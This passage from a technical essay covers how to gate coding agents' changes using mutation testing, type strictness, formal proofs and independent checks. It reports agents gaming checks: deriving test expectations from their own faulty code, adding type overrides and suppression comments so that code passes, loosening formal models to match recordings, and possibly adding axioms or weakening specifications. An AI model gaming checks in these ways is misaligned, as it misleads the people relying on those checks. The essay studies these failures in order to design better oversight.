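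EvoSuite also had the advantage of generating its tests from the corrected version of each program, which a coding agent doesn't have. An agent that has just written a faulty function may take its tests' expected results from that function's output. The tests will then detect mutants, because any edit that changes the output makes a test fail, but they will also fail when someone corrects the fault. An agent that takes expected results from its own code can therefore reach a high mutation score even when those results are wrong. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, wrong expected results were the main reason that suites meeting mutation targets flagged so few faulty programs. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* concludes that detecting every mutant is neither practical nor desirable even for human developers. A list of surviving mutants is more useful to an agent as a guide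 to missing tests than as a target to reduce to zero.

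## Type strictness

Tests check only the inputs someone chose to try, no matter how many mutants they detect. A type checker examines all the code it covers without running it, so it can rule out some mistakes for every input.

### What a type checker proves

Suppose the shop's website uses TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, the main language of web pages. One function adds the delivery charge to an order:

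```typescript
function addDelivery(total: number, delivery: number): number {
  return total + delivery;
}
```

The annotations after the colons declare that both inputs and the result are numbers. If the agent takes the delivery charge from a web form, it gets the text "5" instead of the number 5. For an order of 130 euros, plain JavaScript would join 130 and "5" into "1305". TypeScript rejects the call before the program runs, even if no test covers it.

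If the agent instead passes the 5-euro delivery charge in cents, the type checker accepts the call because 500 is a number, and the customer owes 630 euros instead of 135. The team could prevent this by defining separate types for euros and cents, so what the checker catches depends partly on how precisely developers define their types. But a machine would need a formal specification to prove that the total is right.

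TypeScript's guarantee is also incomplete. The compiler removes the types when it converts a program to JavaScript, so it does not check data the program later receives from a browser or another company's server. Even a fully typed program can therefore end up with text in a variable that is supposed to hold a number.

### Measuring strictness

TypeScript uses gradual typing, which lets developers add types to some parts of a program and leave others unchecked. Where the checker cannot infer a type, it normally assigns `any`, which permits every operation. TypeScript projects can therefore differ greatly in how much of their code the checker examines.

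Strict settings close some of these gaps. `noImplicitAny` reports an error where the checker would otherwise fall back on `any`, and `strictNullChecks` makes developers handle values that may be missing. The `strict` setting turns on both, along with several others.

None of these settings stops a developer or an agent from deliberately writing `any`, which is one kind of type override. Other kinds are type assertions, which make the checker treat a value as having a particular type; non-null assertions, which make it assume a value is not missing; and suppression comments, which hide an error on the next line.

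A team can measure strictness by listing the settings it has enabled, by calculating what share of its variables and functions have definite types, or by counting overrides per thousand lines. The settings are the easiest to read, but they don't show how often the code overrides them.

In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) counted uses of `any` in 305 TypeScript applications. The average was about 10 uses per thousand lines, the median was 7, and the highest was 106. Their tool found only explicit uses of `any`. With `noImplicitAny` off, a project could score zero by leaving out type annotations, so the count is meaningful only if that setting is on.

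### How many bugs types would have caught

Gao, Bird and Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, randomly sampled 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. They took the code from just before each fix and added type annotations around the lines that the fix changed. A bug counted as detectable if the type checker then reported an error and the annotations were consistent with the correct program. Without the second condition, a deliberately wrong annotation could "detect" any bug.

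TypeScript detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 18.5). Flow, a rival checker from Facebook, also detected 60, mostly the same ones. Of TypeScript's 60, 22 became detectable only when version 2.0 introduced strict null checks, so a team that leaves that setting off could miss more than a third of the bugs TypeScript can find.

Mistakes in implementing the specification made up 78 percent of the bugs that neither checker could detect. The second most common kind was text with the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address. A checker usually accepts such text because it cannot tell a right address from a wrong one.

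The 15 percent probably understates the value of types, because the sample includes only bugs that developers had already merged, often after testing and review. It leaves out mistakes that a type checker would have caught but developers found by other means before merging. On the other hand, the researchers knew which lines were faulty and could put their annotations there. They argue that a team already using types throughout would have had most of those annotations in place.

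For a gate, a rough estimate is that types catch 15 percent of the faults that other checks miss. In the earlier example, 10 percent of the agent's changes were faulty and the tests caught half of those. Adding types would reduce the faulty share of passing changes from 5.3 to 4.5 percent, which is still above the 4.2 percent threshold for a 50-euro review.

An agent that runs the type checker as it works gets this benefit before it submits a change, so fewer of its submitted changes are faulty. A fault rate measured on those changes already includes the checker's effect, so a team using that rate should not credit the checker with catching another 15 percent.

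### Comparisons between projects

Bogner and Merkel also compared their 305 TypeScript applications with 299 in JavaScript. On average, bug fixes made up 20.6 percent of commits (saved sets of changes) in the TypeScript projects and 12.6 percent in the JavaScript ones. TypeScript developers also took slightly longer to resolve bugs, 33.0 days compared with 31.9. But the TypeScript code was less complex and had about half as many "code smells", or signs of poor design, per line.

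More bug fixes don't necessarily mean more bugs. TypeScript developers may have documented their fixes more thoroughly, or chosen TypeScript for harder projects. The median TypeScript project was 55 percent larger. Bogner and Merkel considered both explanations but were not fully convinced, partly because of how the TypeScript projects compared with each other. Projects that used `any` more tended to have more code smells (a correlation of 0.26), more complex code (0.19) and slower bug fixes (0.17). But how often a project used `any` had no significant correlation with the share of its commits that fixed bugs (−0.04).

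This result is evidence against using the number of overrides to predict how many faults a project contains. It is weaker evidence about how many faults the checks miss, because a project also records more fixes if it finds more of its faults. The override count also gives an `any` in a debugging script the same weight as one in the payment code.

Such comparisons can settle little, as an older dispute shows. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (Ray, Posnett and colleagues, 2014) examined 729 projects in 17 languages and found that 11 of the languages were associated with more or fewer bug fixes than average, although the effects were small. TypeScript was associated with fewer bug fixes, and JavaScript and Python with more.

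Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, reanalysed the data and found an association for only four languages, with very small effects. The original study had identified bug fixes by searching for words such as "error" and "issue", and Berger and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of the commits labelled as fixes were not bug fixes. According to Bogner and Merkel, they also had to drop TypeScript, because only 16 of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any. Files in a format for storing translations also end in `.ts`.

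Ray, Devanbu and Filkov replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (2019) that the reanalysis had largely replicated their results. They agreed that the effects were small and might not exist. In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), Berger and colleagues objected to causal wording such as "static typing is better than dynamic" and denied that GitHub data could answer the question. Neither side's results would justify giving an agent more autonomy because of a project's language.

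Experiments can separate the effect of types from the choice of project, but the ones Bogner and Merkel describe were small. In one, Hanenberg had 49 students write a parser in a language invented for the study, some with type checking and some without. Type checking did not significantly improve the parsers' results on 400 tests. In another, with 36 participants, Kleinschmager and colleagues found that types helped people fix type errors faster but made no difference for errors in the program's behavior.

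Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026), in *From Logic to Toolchains*, studied the bugs that remain in typed code. They classified 633 bugs from 16 TypeScript projects:

| Kind of bug | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Build tools and configuration | 28% |
| Incorrect use of other code's functions | 14% |
| Type errors | 12% |
| Errors in logic | 10% |
| Crashes while running | 1% |

The remaining bugs included faults in the user interface, tests and the handling of particular cases. Two projects accounted for 72 of the 172 configuration bugs, so the share of configuration bugs may not be typical.

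About one bug in eight was still a type error. These errors often got past the type checker because developers had used `any`, left out annotations or converted types unsafely.

### Rust in Android

Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory outside the space reserved for them, or use memory they have already released. Attackers can exploit such errors to take over a device. The Rust language prevents these errors, partly through its compiler and partly through checks while the program runs. The main exception is code in blocks that developers mark `unsafe`.

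*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. Google describes this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

The Rust figure is based on a single near-miss, which developers fixed before it reached a public release. One bug is usually too few to estimate a rate, but the gap here is large even after allowing for that uncertainty. If such bugs occur independently and at a constant rate, finding one gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number that extends up to 5.6. Even at 5.6, the Rust code's rate would be about 900 times lower.

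Differences between the two bodies of code are harder to adjust for. Teams chose which components to write in Rust, and those components might have had fewer such bugs in any language. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its vulnerabilities. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it, because Rust's rules directly prevent these bugs.

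Memory errors made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. Rollbacks, in which a team withdraws a merged change, are a broader measure. For medium and large changes, Rust's rollback rate was about a quarter of C++'s. Google compared changes of similar size by its Android developers, many of whom use both languages. But if teams use Rust for new components and keep C++ for old, tangled ones, some of the difference may come from the components rather than the language.

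Rust's overrides are also easy to find because they are in `unsafe` blocks, which contain about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. The near-miss came from unsafe code. A gate for memory errors could therefore send every change in an `unsafe` block to a human reviewer and rely more on the compiler for other code.

### Type overrides in agents' code

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript's types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, nine times the average of 0.24 for people. The study did not adjust for request size, so agents may have added more partly because they changed more code. Among the agents, Cursor added about 2.5 uses of `any` for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

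Among requests with a decision, projects accepted about 52 percent of the agents' and 91 percent of the people's. Among all requests, the agents' acceptance rate was higher, at 45.8 percent compared with 25.3 percent, because projects had not yet decided on most of the people's requests. Projects rejected 42.6 percent of all the agents' requests and 2.6 percent of the people's. Acceptance is a poor measure of whether code is correct.

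Overrides such as suppression comments can make an entire codebase pass a type check. In *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026), agents added types to two old JavaScript codebases with a total of 81,000 lines and 633 type errors. The agents cleared every error in 20 minutes, a job that had taken an experienced developer a full working day. They also left an average of 409 suppression comments, or about five per thousand lines.

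Of those comments, 383 were necessary because Pohle's system did not let the agents change how the program behaved. The other 26 were avoidable. Some comments marked real bugs for a person to fix, which is a sensible use of overrides. But the code that passed the check still had all its original faults.

### Typed and untyped work by agents

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, report a case study at the electronics manufacturer Pegatron. One developer spent four weeks working with Anthropic's Claude Opus and then four with GLM, an open-weight model, on a codebase that used both Python and TypeScript. The researchers counted how many commits were fixes:

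| Model | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 46 of 95 (48%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| GLM | 198 of 228 (87%) | 50 of 79 (63%) |

Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's compiler exposed errors while the agent was still working, so fewer needed a separate fix later. They state that the gap between languages was not statistically significant within either period. That is clearly true for Opus, but a chi-squared test on the GLM counts gives a value of about 21, which would be highly significant if the commits were independent. However, one developer made all the commits, and 58 consecutive commits were fixes, so they were not independent.

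The comparison also doesn't cleanly test typed against untyped code, because the team ran a type checker on its Python code too. The languages also did different jobs, with Python used for the server and TypeScript for the user interface. Switching from Opus to GLM, which also involved a different agent program, made a larger difference than the language did, raising the share of fixes by 38 percentage points in Python and 22 in TypeScript.

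In one of GLM's Python faults, a variable could receive either a list or a dictionary (a set of named values), but the code did not allow for both. The type checker rejected it. In another case, a connection between two internal services picked up proxy settings that sent its traffic outside the company's network. The types were all correct, and the fault appeared only when the program ran.

Type checks can also slow an agent down. In *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025), Ronacher describes informal tests in which an agent performed worse when type checks were added. The agent found the type errors only after it had got its program running. Fixing them used up much of its context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and checking after every edit used even more. Complicated TypeScript types confused the agent, but Go's simple, strictly enforced types worked well.

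Agents have improved considerably since those tests, and an agent that works more slowly may still let fewer faults through. But the objection matters for how a team writes its types, because an agent that cannot understand an error has more reason to override it. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) earlier found that type checking neither helped nor hindered code models across 19 languages. Those models wrote single functions without seeing the checker's errors, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can respond to them.

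### Why a "typed" label is not enough

Whether strict typing rules out a fault depends on the kind of fault and on how the team uses types:

| Fault | Does strict typing rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Text passed where a function expects a number | Yes, if both have definite types |
| Use of a value that may be missing | Yes, with strict null checks |
| Misspelled name of a field or function | Yes, if the checker has its definition |
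| Use of memory outside the reserved space | Yes, in Rust outside `unsafe` blocks |
| Euros confused with cents | Only if they have separate types |
| Wrong discount or missing rule | Usually not |
| Wrong web address or server setting | Usually not |

An override can remove any of these protections, and its effect can extend well beyond the line where it appears. For example, the agent might read an order from a web request like this:

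```typescript
const order: any = JSON.parse(request);
const total = addDelivery(order.total, order.delivry);
```

The agent has misspelled "delivery", so the second value is missing and JavaScript cannot calculate a total. The checker would reject the misspelling if `order` had a definite type, but with `any` it accepts this mistake and every similar one wherever the program uses `order`.

A "typed" label does not show how strictly a project applies type checking. The projects that Bogner and Merkel studied all used TypeScript, yet they ranged from no uses of `any` to 106 per thousand lines. A readiness score that awards points for having a type checker could rate both extremes the same. A count of overrides at least shows how often developers have bypassed the checker.

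The count still can't give a miss rate, and no study here establishes a safe number. It is more useful for individual changes. A gate could require strict settings and send changes to a person if they add an override, loosen a setting or use a value of type `any`. For the remaining changes, the reviewer can spend less time looking for type errors, but the team still needs other evidence that the discount is right.

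## Formal specifications and proofs

A formal specification can provide that evidence. For the discount rule, it might state that the function returns the sum of the prices minus 20 if the sum is at least 100 and the order has no gift voucher, and otherwise returns the sum. A proof is a series of logical steps showing that the code always does this, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the function meets the specification for every possible order, including the order of exactly 100 euros that the agent's tests left out. A type checker usually proves something much weaker, such as that the result is a number.

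Readers don't have to trust whoever wrote a formal proof. In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a small core program checks each step and rejects a wrong proof however persuasive it looks. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 takes about 60,000 lines of Rocq, but to rely on it, a reader has to understand only the theorem and its definitions. An agent can attempt a proof as often as it likes without supervision, because the checker rejects failed attempts.

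### A specification for sorting

The discount specification is almost a copy of the code, so someone who misunderstands the rule could easily make the same mistake in both. Specifications are more useful when a result is easier to describe than to compute. Suppose the shop wants to list its order totals from lowest to highest. A first attempt at a specification might be:

for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]

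A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two totals in the wrong order. The proof checker would be right to accept the program, but the shop would lose its orders. The specification also has to require that every total appears as often in the output as in the input:

for every value v: count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Weaker additions still let wrong programs through. If the input is [3, 1, 3], the specifications allow these outputs:

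| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same length, same set of values | Ordered, same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| [0, 0, 0] | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| [1, 1, 3] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out |
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Even the last specification does not limit how long the program may take.

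Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call a specification sound if it allows no wrong results and complete if it allows every right one. If *I* is the set of input-output pairs that people intend and *F* is the set that the formal specification allows, then:

sound: F ⊆ I

complete: I ⊆ F

The first attempt at the sorting specification is complete but unsound. If it instead required each total to be strictly greater than the one before, and kept the count condition, it would be sound but incomplete, because a correct program would fail the check whenever two orders had the same total.

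For a gate, an unsound specification is usually more dangerous than an incomplete one, because it lets faults through, while an incomplete one mostly causes false alarms. Preconditions, which state what inputs a program must handle, are an exception. If the precondition for sorting says that no two orders have the same total, a program that deletes duplicates will pass with a valid proof, because the proof does not cover the lists on which the program fails.

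### Checking a model and proving the code

Engineers can also apply formal methods to a simplified model of a system, and commonly do so for systems in which many things happen at once. Suppose two customers try to buy the shop's last lamp, and each checkout reads the number in stock and then lowers it by one. A model would describe the stock, each checkout's progress and the steps that can change them. Engineers would also write an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "the shop never sells more lamps than it has". A model checker then explores the possible orders of events, either all of them or up to some depth. Here it would find that both checkouts can read "1" before either lowers the number, so the shop sells the lamp twice.

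If the formal model treats reading and lowering the stock as a single step, the model checker finds nothing wrong, but the real code still sells the lamp twice. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often write models that omit important behaviour, which can hide faults, and include states the real system never reaches, which can cause false alarms.

Agents may also describe a textbook system instead of the one they were asked to model. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude produced essentially the model in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the protocol Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same research project, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent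 on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

Engineers can test a model of a program by recording what the program does and checking that the model permits it. An agent that has to make this test pass may make the model more permissive. For example, if the model lets a server vote for any candidate in an election, it will permit every recorded election, along with votes that the real code forbids. Specula, an agent system that writes and checks models, therefore uses recorded runs to find behaviour that the model lacks and invariants to find illegal behaviour that it allows. In one case, an agent changed a model so that a delayed message could erase committed data. The model then matched the recordings but broke an invariant.

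Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reproduced all 249 in the real code. They had reported 89, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking exposed 200 of the bugs, and an exhaustive search to a limited depth found 187 of those, usually within nine steps. Specula is good at finding bugs, but these numbers don't show what share of bugs it misses. A gate can reasonably block a change when Specula reproduces a fault in it, but a clean result is a much weaker reason to skip review.

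A proof about the code itself avoids the gap between model and program if a reliable tool translates the code into mathematics or the proof applies directly to the compiled program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Many libraries already have fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library random data to try to make it crash. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned each harness into a theorem that the compiled program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. An agent then wrote the proof, typically about 600,000 lines of Rocq. By comparison, the human-written proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

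Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties of the messaging app Signal, such as that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is still a lot to review, but the proof is about 250 times longer. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the result covers a program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not all of Signal's library.

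### What a proof leaves open

The developers of seL4 publish a list of what their proofs take for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main assumptions are:

- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines written directly for the processor are correct (the number is for ARM chips).
- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines correctly load the kernel and set up its initial state.
- **Hardware:** the chip works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
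- **Memory management:** the kernel handles caches and address translation correctly.
- **Other devices:** hardware that can write directly to memory does not overwrite the kernel.
- **Side channels:** for the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every route by which they could. The developers know that it does not, since it leaves out timing.

The compiler used to be on this list. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so the developers no longer have to trust the compiler there.

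seL4's record suggests that these assumptions deserve attention. seL4 reports no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since developers completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but years of testing and use support it. Outside researchers had a similar result with CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. They spent about six years of processor time looking for programs that it would translate wrongly. CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such errors.

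*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Some could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example where the verified code relied on the operating system or the network to behave in a certain way.

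A gate could use this boundary. If an agent changes verified code, the checker has to accept a new proof before the change can merge. If it changes code that the proof only assumes to be correct, such as seL4's boot code, the proof gives no reason to skip review. A team would need an up-to-date list of that code, because a "verified" label on the whole project does not show which parts the proof covers.

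A proof also makes assumptions about how other programs will use the code. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The fuzz harness reads only once, and a proof based on the harness shows that a single read never causes a crash. But if a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, the library wrongly compares the second request with the full 64 bytes instead of the 24 that remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. Reading in chunks is normal, so the proof misses a fault that ordinary use would trigger.

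Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can call a library's functions in any legal order. They used agents to write such harnesses for 29 of the libraries that Anthropic and Theorem had worked on, then reviewed the harnesses by hand. On average, the new harnesses called 89.3 percent of each library's functions, compared with 22.1 percent for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, which parses JSON data, the share rose from 6.5 to 100 percent. Most of the proofs from fuzz harnesses therefore cover only a small part of a library's functions.

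The broader harnesses are not yet proofs, and Lim and colleagues published them as a challenge for others to prove. The harnesses allow sequences of calls of any length, so the prover has to find a condition that stays true after every call, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the data". Lim and colleagues left out two cryptography libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness for all of them would be too large for people to review properly.

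### Agents that write specifications

Few projects will have specifications if people have to write them all. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether agents could write them instead, using 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The agents had to turn each problem into a specification for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs.

Codeforces is an unusual source of test cases because competitors can "hack" each other's programs by finding inputs that make them fail. If a hacked program gives a wrong answer, the input and that answer form a pair that a sound specification must rule out. On average, each problem had 55 such pairs, 21 invalid inputs and more than 150 tests of whether the specification allowed valid inputs and correct answers. The agents saw only three examples, all valid.

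| Model | Specification passed every test with valid inputs and correct answers | It also ruled out every invalid input and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the Codex specifications that passed the first set of tests failed the second. Testing them only on correct examples would not have revealed these failures. Three open-weight models solved between 21.5 and 25.5 percent of the problems.

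Many of the errors came from writing the specification rather than from solving the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had one right answer for each input and for which Codex had written a wrong specification. Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of them. An agent's coding skill is therefore a poor guide to whether its specifications are right.

Asking a model to review the specifications helped only partly. Codex reviewed its own specifications and judged 49 of the 191 wrong ones (25.7 percent) to be correct. A different model might have caught more.

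Newer models would probably score higher on the whole benchmark. But contest problems define their inputs and outputs much more precisely than a manager's request for "20 off" does, so the scores may overstate how well agents would do in an ordinary company.

When an agent writes both the program and its proof, it can choose a program that is easier to prove correct. *Vero* (2026) compares agents that could choose their own implementation with agents that were given a fixed one. In five cases where the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one, it proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the fixed version. Simplifying the algorithm is often good engineering, since simpler code is also easier for people to understand. But if the original was complicated because it had to be fast, and the specification covers only results, the replacement can be proved correct and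 still be too slow, so the team would have to measure speed separately.

### Mathematics under a proof checker

Mathematics is the strongest case for letting agents work alone under a proof checker. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that AI systems have helped solve several long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also reports that they have translated proofs that won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and filled gaps in the reasoning. A person does not have to approve each step, because Lean accepts only valid steps and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

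The claim is also easier to check than it is in most software. A famous problem usually has a short statement that mathematicians agreed on long before any agent tried to prove it. The theorem does not depend on a network, a boot process or unexpected customer behavior.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers deliberately gave AI systems false claims to translate into Lean. One claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system translated the claim but specified that x was a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement applied to no values of x and could be proved, even though the original claim was false.

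This kind of mistake can be hard to notice because the translated statement looks so much like the original. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that wrote graduate-level statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning, so about a third of the accepted statements were wrong.

The team also has to check what the proof relies on. Lean lets an author add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so an agent could assume what it was supposed to prove. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a review that lists the axioms behind each proof and rejects any axiom that was not there at the start. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) also audits axioms, and for some tasks adds an independent comparison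 tool. Software can do both of these checks, but someone who understands the problem still has to decide whether the statement is the right one.

The same division of work is possible in software. In DeepMind's Signal project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) also gives these jobs to separate agents, and freezes the statement before the second agent tries to prove or refute it. Freezing stops the proving agent from weakening the statement, but it does not fix a statement that was bad to begin with.

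### What a gate could measure

It is easiest to measure whether a specification exists and whether a proof covers the code the agent changed. A gate can use this the way it uses changed-line coverage. But the empty-list program would pass such a gate, so the gate also needs some measure of how much the specification requires.

One such measure is the share of a library's functions that the proof covers. For a single function, a tool could search for an input for which the specification permits two different outputs. The first sorting specification permits both an empty list and [0, 0, 0] for the same input, which should prompt someone to recheck it. Some specifications permit several outputs for good reason, such as when the shop may deliver by any of several equally short routes. The tool should also confirm that at least one realistic input meets the preconditions, since otherwise the proof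 may be as empty as the one about 3ˣ = 5.

The most informative test is whether the specification rejects programs known to be wrong. This resembles mutation testing, except that it tests the specification rather than the test suite. The team could collect old bugs, add mutants and include likely misreadings, such as a discount of 20 percent. A program that violates the specification cannot have a valid proof, so the share of these wrong programs that satisfy the specification is an estimate of the miss rate.

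Suppose the shop's specifications reject all 60 wrong programs in such a collection. By the earlier rule for clean samples, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. If 10 percent of the agent's changes are faulty, up to about 0.55 percent of the passing changes would be faulty. That is below the 0.83 percent threshold for skipping a 50-euro review when a fault costs 10,000 euros, but too high to skip review of the change that could erase customer records. The estimate assumes that the agent's future mistakes resemble the 60 in the collection and occur in code the proof covers.

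A gate should also record where the specification came from. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project that takes its specifications from published standards, which people wrote independently of Microsoft's code. A specification that an agent infers from existing code is riskier, because the agent may mistake a bug for intended behaviour. Such a specification can still help a team check whether an agent's rewrite has changed what the code does.

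As Ghanem argues, formal verification can make a check independent of the agent for the faults it covers, but only if the agent does not control the specification. An agent that does could misread "20 off" as 20 percent and put that error in both the specification and the code, and the proof would still be valid. A gate should therefore send every specification change to a person, even if it lets the agent change verified code freely.

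The shop's manager probably can't read Lean, but a tool could calculate the totals that the specification requires for a few sample orders. An order of 200 euros would come to 160 instead of 180, and the manager would see the mistake at once. seL4's developers similarly use tests to confirm that the verified kernel behaves as they intended, not just as they specified.

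## Whether the checks fail independently of the agent

The manager notices the wrong total because they know what "20 off" meant. But if a test suite or a reviewing model repeats the agent's misunderstanding, it may miss a larger share of the agent's own faults than of planted faults or old bugs.

### Tasks that are hard for both

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics for programs that several people write separately, and Ghanem applies it to an agent and its checks. Let *b* be the chance that the agent makes a fault on a given task, and *t* the chance that the checks miss a fault on that task. If the difficulty of the task is all that links the two, then averaging over all tasks (E stands for the average) gives:

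escape rate = E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

If the agent and the checks fail independently, the escape rate is E[*b*] × E[*t*]. The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), is positive when both tend to do badly on the same tasks.

Suppose 90 percent of the agent's tasks at the shop are easy, such as changing the amount of a discount, and the rest are hard, such as working out refunds for partly cancelled orders.

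| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of a fault (*b*) | 2% | 50% | 6.8% |
| Chance that the checks miss it (*t*) | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Escape rate | 0.2% | 40% | 4.2% |

Multiplying the two averages, 6.8 percent and 17 percent, gives an escape rate of 1.2 percent. The true rate is 4.2 percent, and the covariance accounts for the difference. The coincident-failure ratio, the true rate divided by the rate under independence, is about 3.6. The checks miss 17 percent of faults on an average task but 61 percent of the faults this agent makes, because most of those faults are in hard tasks.

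The difference is large enough to change whether a gate should require review. If the failures were independent, 1.2 percent of passing changes would be faulty, and a 50-euro review would not be worthwhile if a fault costs 2,000 euros. The true share is 4.3 percent, just above the 4.2 percent threshold at which review becomes worthwhile. About 96 percent of the faulty changes that pass come from hard tasks, so a team that could recognise those tasks in advance could review only them and rely on the checks for the rest.

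The formula can still underestimate the escape rate when the agent writes its own tests, because a mistake in the code may cause the same mistake in a test. If the tests repeated the agent's mistake on every hard task, the escape rate in the example would rise to 5.2 percent.

### Agents that test their own code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much an agent's code influences the tests it writes. Five language models wrote programs for tasks from three public benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept a faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. The model that wrote the program then wrote new tests, either in the same session or in a fresh one where it saw only the task description.

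Tests from the original session caught about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests from a fresh session. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Average line coverage was 95 to 99 percent for every model in both conditions, so a coverage gate would not have separated the two kinds of test. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

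A fresh session is an easy improvement, but the same model may misread the task in the same way. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed programs that agents had written for engineering simulations. In 71 of them (28.5 percent), the program and the agent's checks shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in its code and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected test results.

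Shared assumptions can cause false alarms too. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to judge solutions to coding tasks, and some of these programs imposed conditions that the task did not justify. In eight of the 16 cases examined, the agents had tested their programs only on solutions that already met the unjustified condition, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

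### Separately written programs that fail together

Having someone else write the tests removes the influence of the agent's code, but two authors who never communicate can still make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Once the programs had passed the required 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

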